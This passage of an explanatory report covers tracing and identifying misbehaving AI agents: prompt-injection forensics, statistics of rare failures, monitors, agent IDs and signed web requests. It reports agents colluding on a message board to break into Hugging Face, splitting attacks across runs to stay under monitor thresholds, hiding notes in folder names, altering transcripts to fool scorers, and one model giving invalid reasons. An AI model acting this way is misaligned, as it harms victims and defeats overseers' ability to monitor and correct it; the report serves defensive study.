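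Replays also need many runs, especially when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an agent attacks in 20% of runs, and researchers want to know whether removing one sentence from the prompt halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 200 runs with the sentence and 200 without it. If the original rate is one in 10,000, they need nearly half a million runs of each kind.

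### Was the agent hijacked?

When an agent does something harmful, its developer may want to know whether an outsider planted instructions in something it read. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, reconstruct this from the agent's log:

1. The system starts from a suspicious action and goes back to the user's most recent request.
2. It lists the items that the agent fetched or created in between. It uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which items led to which later actions.
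3. It compares each action with what the request authorises, including the kind of action, its target and any limits.
4. It follows the unauthorised actions back to the outside item that prompted them.

In one example, a user asks an agent to download a program from a website and upload it to GitHub. Text planted on the website makes the agent add an attacker's login key to the user's account and, after doing more of the user's task, clear its own memory. An investigator who notices only the cleared memory can follow the chain of actions back to the key and revoke it. Methods that link actions only when data passes between them would miss part of the chain, because clearing the memory uses no data from the earlier steps.

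Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks with ordinary logs of 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer found the planted text's entry point in 94% of cases, and about 94% of the steps it attributed to attacks were part of those attacks.

This is good evidence that a developer can find planted text when it is present. But the 94% doesn't measure how often the system would wrongly blame a web page for something the model did by itself. If hijackings cause only a small share of incidents, even occasional mistakes of that kind could outnumber the real hijackings, just as false alarms outnumber real ones in intrusion detection.

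The method also assumes that nobody has altered the logs, and it relies on the agent's written reasoning. Both could be a problem in cases like those of July 2026, in which some OpenAI agents tampered with their transcripts and Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for its actions. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator might correctly trace an agent's behaviour to a message it had read, and then find that another copy of the same model had written the message.

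### Why copies of one model behave differently

Copies of a model share its weights, but they get different tasks, make different random choices and read different things. Small differences can determine whether an agent finds an opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking exercises, but only about 1,200 used the message board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR found that the agents that joined recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

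Those figures don't prove that the board changed the agents' behaviour, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find it. Showing the board to a randomly chosen group of agents and hiding it from the rest would give better evidence.

If agents do copy each other's misbehaviour, testing them one at a time can be misleading. Suppose that 40% of agents cheat when they can see another agent cheating, and 2% cheat when they can't (the numbers are invented). If a share s of the agents can see another one cheating, the overall rate of cheating is

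0.4s + 0.02(1 − s).

When s is 0.5, the rate is 21%. A developer who tested each agent alone would measure 2% and underestimate it more than tenfold.

### What a clean test can't rule out

Suppose that a developer runs an agent 10,000 times and sees no misbehaviour. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

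(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

With n = 10,000, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. If customers run the agent 10 million times a day, a clean test is compatible with up to 3,000 bad runs a day. To lower the limit to one bad run a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean test runs.

A sample can easily miss rare events. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 of its transcripts from security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. A random sample of 10,000 of those transcripts would have missed all three about 80% of the time.

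Small tests can also make models look more different than they are. In AISI's test, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each if AISI divided the runs evenly. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the 21% observed for Mythos 5.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. If the 10,000 test runs come from 40 groups of 250 agents, and misbehaviour spreads through a whole group once it starts, the developer has made only 40 independent observations. Even if the test finds no misbehaviour, outbreaks could still occur in up to about 7% of groups.

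Even a very large test covers only the conditions the developer tried. OpenAI saw the rate of attacks on infrastructure change about a hundredfold with a different harness and instructions, so a limit measured in one harness is weak evidence of the limit in another.

### When no single transcript contains the attack

Agents can divide harmful work so that each one's record looks incomplete or fairly innocent. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found 14 credentials that users had accidentally published and posted them to the message board. Another checked that a certain input could make Hugging Face's servers run a command, but didn't run one. An agent later used the same method to run a command. A different agent read files of stolen results that others had uploaded, without contacting the compromised servers.

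Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after five suspicious steps in one run, and an attack takes 20 such steps. One agent carrying out the whole attack would set off the alarm, but ten agents taking two steps each would not. The developer could catch them only by combining their records.

Comparing every pair of records soon becomes impractical. The 1,300 transcripts that METR studied form about 840,000 pairs, and 10 million runs would form about 50 trillion. A developer can instead list the credentials, files and addresses that each run uses, and look for unusual ones that several runs share. This should work especially well for tests in which each agent is meant to be alone, because there are few innocent explanations for the same stolen credential appearing in two such runs.

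METR used similar links to work out which agents had done what, matching messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. It found that some agents acted as coordinators. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinator. A developer who read only the transcripts of the agents that broke into Hugging Face might have missed the agent that organised much of the earlier research into cheating.

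Comparing records also helps to expose tampering, because a message that an agent deletes from its own transcript may survive on the board or in another agent's transcript. METR found altered tool records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied. The alterations it found were small, obvious experiments aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people. METR may have missed more skilful tampering.

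Three researchers had far more material than they could read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to make clear that another agent's actions were malicious. METR saw no evidence that the agents doing the analysis lied deliberately, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

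### Monitors that know only old incidents

A monitor built from past misbehaviour can miss the same behaviour in a new form, much as a virus signature can miss a modified virus. In May, OpenAI's agents left each other notes in files on the package server. After the company rebuilt the server in July, the agents put messages in folder names instead. Other agents used descriptive labels attached to stored files. A monitor that searched files for notes would have missed both.

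OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so catching the same attack would not show how well the monitor handles a different kind of misbehaviour.

Searches of old records can fail in the same way. Anthropic's first scan missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access, which included a fourth incident from January 2026. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first stage picked out. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about unauthorised internet access,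 but the first stage might have missed agents that only left notes for each other on an internal server. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned around 40,000 of its earlier transcripts.

General security alarms did better in June and July 2026. A network scan, a failed server, odd account activity and traffic through Tor all attracted attention because they looked abnormal, even though nobody had written a rule for agents that form a message board or invent people to support their code. An agent that misbehaved using only its ordinary permissions would give such alarms much less to detect.

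A developer can narrow the definition of normal because it knows what it asked each agent to do. An agent solving an exercise on a simulated network has no reason to message other agents or open accounts under false names, so a monitor can report either the first time it happens. Such limits are harder to set for a general assistant. If a user tells an agent to fix whatever is making a website slow, reading the server's passwords might be part of the job.

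## Can agents be made identifiable in advance?

A victim wouldn't need to identify an agent from its traces if the agent carried identification and somebody recorded who was using it. As of late 2026, a website can check which company's service sent a signed request, but it usually can't tell which user or instance was behind it. Identification works for agents whose operators want websites to recognise them, but attackers can omit it, use somebody else's, or run an open-weight model that no company monitors.

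### What an agent's ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system its own ID, much as each aircraft has its own tail number. The ID has an *identifier*, which is a unique string, and *attributes*, such as earlier incidents and links to any agents that created the instance. The model's name isn't enough, because two instances of one model can have different users and instructions, and an outsider may have hijacked one of them.

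The links between agents matter most when an agent delegates its work. Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to run telephone scams:

1. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different companies. Each has an ID that links to the first agent's ID.
2. The telephone service records the sub-agent's ID with every call.
3. Victims complain, and the police get the IDs from the telephone service.
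4. The police follow the links to the first agent and ask the company that runs it who the user is.

Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do this without IDs by tracing internet addresses, so the main benefit would be speed. The scheme also fails if the fraudster uses a company that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone service blocks agents without one.

An ID is useful only if it is hard to fake. Somebody could alter it on the way to a website, which an encrypted connection prevents, or invent one in a company's name, which a digital signature exposes. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To stop this, the company has to bind the ID to each message that its own agent sends.

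*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *identity binding* for linking an agent to a legally recognised person or company. The agent's ID needn't reveal who that is, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

### How a website checks a signature

No instance-level ID is in general use, but some agents already sign their web requests. Websites used to recognise automated visitors by the user-agent string, which anyone can copy, or by IP address, which customers of a cloud company may share. A newer method, Web Bot Auth, uses a pair of keys. The agent's operator signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't forge one. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe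 the procedure:

1. The operator publishes its public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs a short statement containing the website's domain name, the current time, an expiry time and the address of the key.
3. The request carries the signature and the address of the key.
4. The website fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
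5. If the signature is valid, the website treats the key's address as the sender's identity and can log, limit or block it.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An attacker could set up a new address, sign every request correctly and then abandon the address. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest operators, so they don't try to prevent this.

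Signatures can also be stolen. A basic signature is valid for a whole website, so anyone who intercepts one request can reuse its signature there until it expires. The draft recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours, while Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, suggests about a minute. A stolen private key is worse because the operator can't cancel it directly. It can remove the matching public key from its list, but websites will accept signatures made with the stolen key until their saved copies of the list expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

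*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and an Amazon platform for agents sign their requests. Google signs only some of its own and advises websites to keep relying mainly on address checks. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that Visa and Mastercard have built schemes on the same method so that shops can recognise registered shopping agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, but it isn't yet a finished standard. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, signing is still niche on the open web.

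### One request from user to website

Suppose Maria asks an assistant to buy a concert ticket. The assistant runs in a cloud browser and signs its requests. It then starts guessing passwords on the ticket seller's staff login page.

| Party | What it can check at the time | What the ticket seller could learn from it later |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the assistant | Maria's account, payment card and instructions | Which account, instance and instructions led to the guesses |
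| Model provider, if it is a different company | The assistant company's account and the text sent to the model | What the model read and wrote, but perhaps not Maria's name |
| Company that hosts the browser | The assistant company's account | Which customer was using the machine |
| Network in front of the website | The signature | Who signed the request, and when |
| Ticket seller | The signature, or the network's verdict on it | From its own logs, which pages the agent opened and which passwords it tried |

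The seller knows almost immediately whom to contact, which Hugging Face didn't when OpenAI's agents broke in. But what the seller can learn about Maria depends on other companies' records and their willingness to share them. The records also may not show whether Maria asked for the attack, a web page prompted it, or the model came up with it.

The signature may identify only the platform the agent runs on. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", which take instructions from many users while the platform signs for all of them. If the ticket seller blocks that signature, it loses every customer who uses the platform. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare now offers a Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to develop standards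 for this kind of identification, but hasn't named its members.

A code like this can help victims warn each other only if an account has the same code on every website, but the websites could then use that code to combine their records of what the user does. Using a different code on each website would protect the user better, although it would make the warnings useless because other websites couldn't recognize the account.

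Other proposals would tie agents more closely to people. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes credentials that name both the agent and its owner, so that an auditor can follow a chain of delegation back to a person. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a key doesn't prove who the operator is or that the agent's code is unaltered. Its prototype combines a biometric check of the operator with a cryptographic proof of which program is running. The proof could reveal that someone had replaced the program, but an unaltered agent can still misbehave.

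### Customer checks and old logs

An agent's ID leads to a real person only if some company has checked the customer's identity. A model provider can ask for an identity document, verify the payment card and keep a record of both with the account. It can then use its logs to link attacks on different victims, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

Companies that rent out computing power can make the same checks, and a new US rule gives some of them a strong reason to. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre therefore has to know who its remote customers are. But BIS (2026), the export-control agency that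 issued the rule, says it is meant to close a loophole in the limits on chip exports. An intruder who rents one or two machines may use too little computing power for the rule to matter.

Logs help only if they still exist when a victim asks for them. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) cites an average of eight months to identify and contain a data breach. By then, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have nothing left from the break-in. The EU's AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk to be kept for at least six months, which would also be too short in an average case.

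### Who has to report an incident?

Egan and Nie of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argue that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used AI. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 on its own service, but similar attacks that use other models may go unnoticed.

Several laws require reports from victims or developers:

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
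|---|---|---|---|
| US incident-reporting act of 2022 (CIRCIA) | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Waiting for its final rule |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Took effect in January 2026 |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy and health | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Applies through national laws |
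| EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Has applied since August 2025 |

A victim can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, and the report required by NIS2 covers the likely threat or root cause, but not specifically whether an AI agent was involved. The two laws for developers mainly cover severe harm. California's definition of an incident mostly involves death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a developer whose agent quietly copied another company's files might not have to report it. Neither law requires the developer to tell the victim.

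Egan and Nie want more investigation as well as faster reports, so they propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time experts and the power to demand evidence. Their model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the 2023 theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then said it was adopting all 16 recommendations the board made to it. That board had part-time members and couldn't compel anyone to cooperate, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025.

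The power to demand evidence would help in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where METR could study the agents' transcripts only because OpenAI agreed. It would help much less against an attacker who ran an open-weight model at home, because no company would have the transcripts.

### Who remains unidentified?

Open-weight models are the biggest gap in identifying agents in advance, since no provider checks or records who runs them on private hardware. Egan and Nie wrote in February 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the most advanced models. If the lag is similar for hacking, an attacker loses little capability by using an open-weight model to avoid providers' checks, and those checks keep a new capability from such attackers for only months. An attacker who rents hardware for the model still leaves account records with the computing provider, but that company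 doesn't normally see the prompts.

Stolen accounts are a different problem because they produce evidence against the wrong person. Suppose criminals have stolen 1,000 of an agent service's million accounts and use 100 of them for attacks, while ten customers carry out attacks from their own accounts. The ID would then lead to an innocent account holder for 100 of the 110 attacking accounts, or 91%. These invented numbers illustrate why Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive. The accused may lack the money or expertise to show that the system was wrong.

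Certificates of good behaviour can mislead too. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that claimed to check sites' policies, were significantly less trustworthy than sites without the seal. An untrustworthy site has more to gain from a seal, and the operator of an untrustworthy agent might seek certification for the same reason.

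A misaligned agent may also lose its identification without meaning to hide. If the operator's software signs requests as they leave the operator's network, any requests the agent sends by another route will be unsigned. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from short-lived machines, so signing requests at the usual exit from OpenAI's network would probably not have covered them.

### The privacy objection

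Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make unusual ideas harder to express. A personal agent may spend months shopping, reading and writing for its user. If it kept the same ID, websites could track it as they track people with cookies, and advertisers or political campaigns could try to influence it. A government could also force the agent's operator to name the user.

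There are several replies:

- Web Bot Auth identifies a service and not its users, and Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to one individual.
- An ID could prove that a real person is responsible without saying who.
- Users could choose a pseudonym. Fortune (2026) describes a Cloudflare service that gives a user a permanent web address to assign to agents, with an option to remain pseudonymous.
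- Websites could require IDs only for risky actions, such as large payments, and let other agents in without them.

The last reply is the most convincing, because limiting IDs to risky actions avoids collecting most of the identifying information. A bank already has to know who is sending a large payment, but an agent that reads public web pages for a journalist has little need for an ID. A pseudonym with a permanent address still lets websites connect one visit to the next, and a hidden name is safe only until somebody steals the database or a court orders its release.

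Someone also has to decide which agents count as trustworthy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that to get onto Cloudflare's lists, operators must apply, meet its policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare sells the tools that block everybody else, so it has an interest in the outcome. People who run their own agents could be locked out of much of the web. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service for issuing IDs, like the one that made encryption certificates easy for small websites to get, though attackers could use it too.

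### What would a missing ID mean?

At present, a missing signature means almost nothing, because most web requests don't have one. It would mean more if nearly all legitimate agents signed. Suppose that a share m of all agent requests are malicious and none of those carry a signature, while a share c of the legitimate ones do. The share of unsigned agent requests that are malicious is then

m / [m + (1 − m)(1 − c)].

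With m = 0.1% (an invented figure), this gives:

| Legitimate agent requests that carry a signature | Unsigned agent requests that are malicious |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

So even if 99% of legitimate requests were signed, about ten of every eleven unsigned requests would be harmless. A website could reasonably limit what unsigned agents may do, but it would be wrong to treat each one as an attacker.

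The calculation also assumes that the website can tell agents from people. If it can't, and half of all requests come from people, only about 0.1% of unsigned requests are malicious even when 99% of legitimate agents' requests are signed. The website would still need other evidence, such as the timing of requests, to recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. And if attackers start signing requests from newly created addresses, websites will have to judge signers by their history, as antivirus companies judge unfamiliar files.

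Missing identification is far more informative inside a company, which can give each of its agents an ID and require them to use it. If the activity on an employee's account is timed like an agent's and no registered agent is using the account, the company has good reason to investigate.
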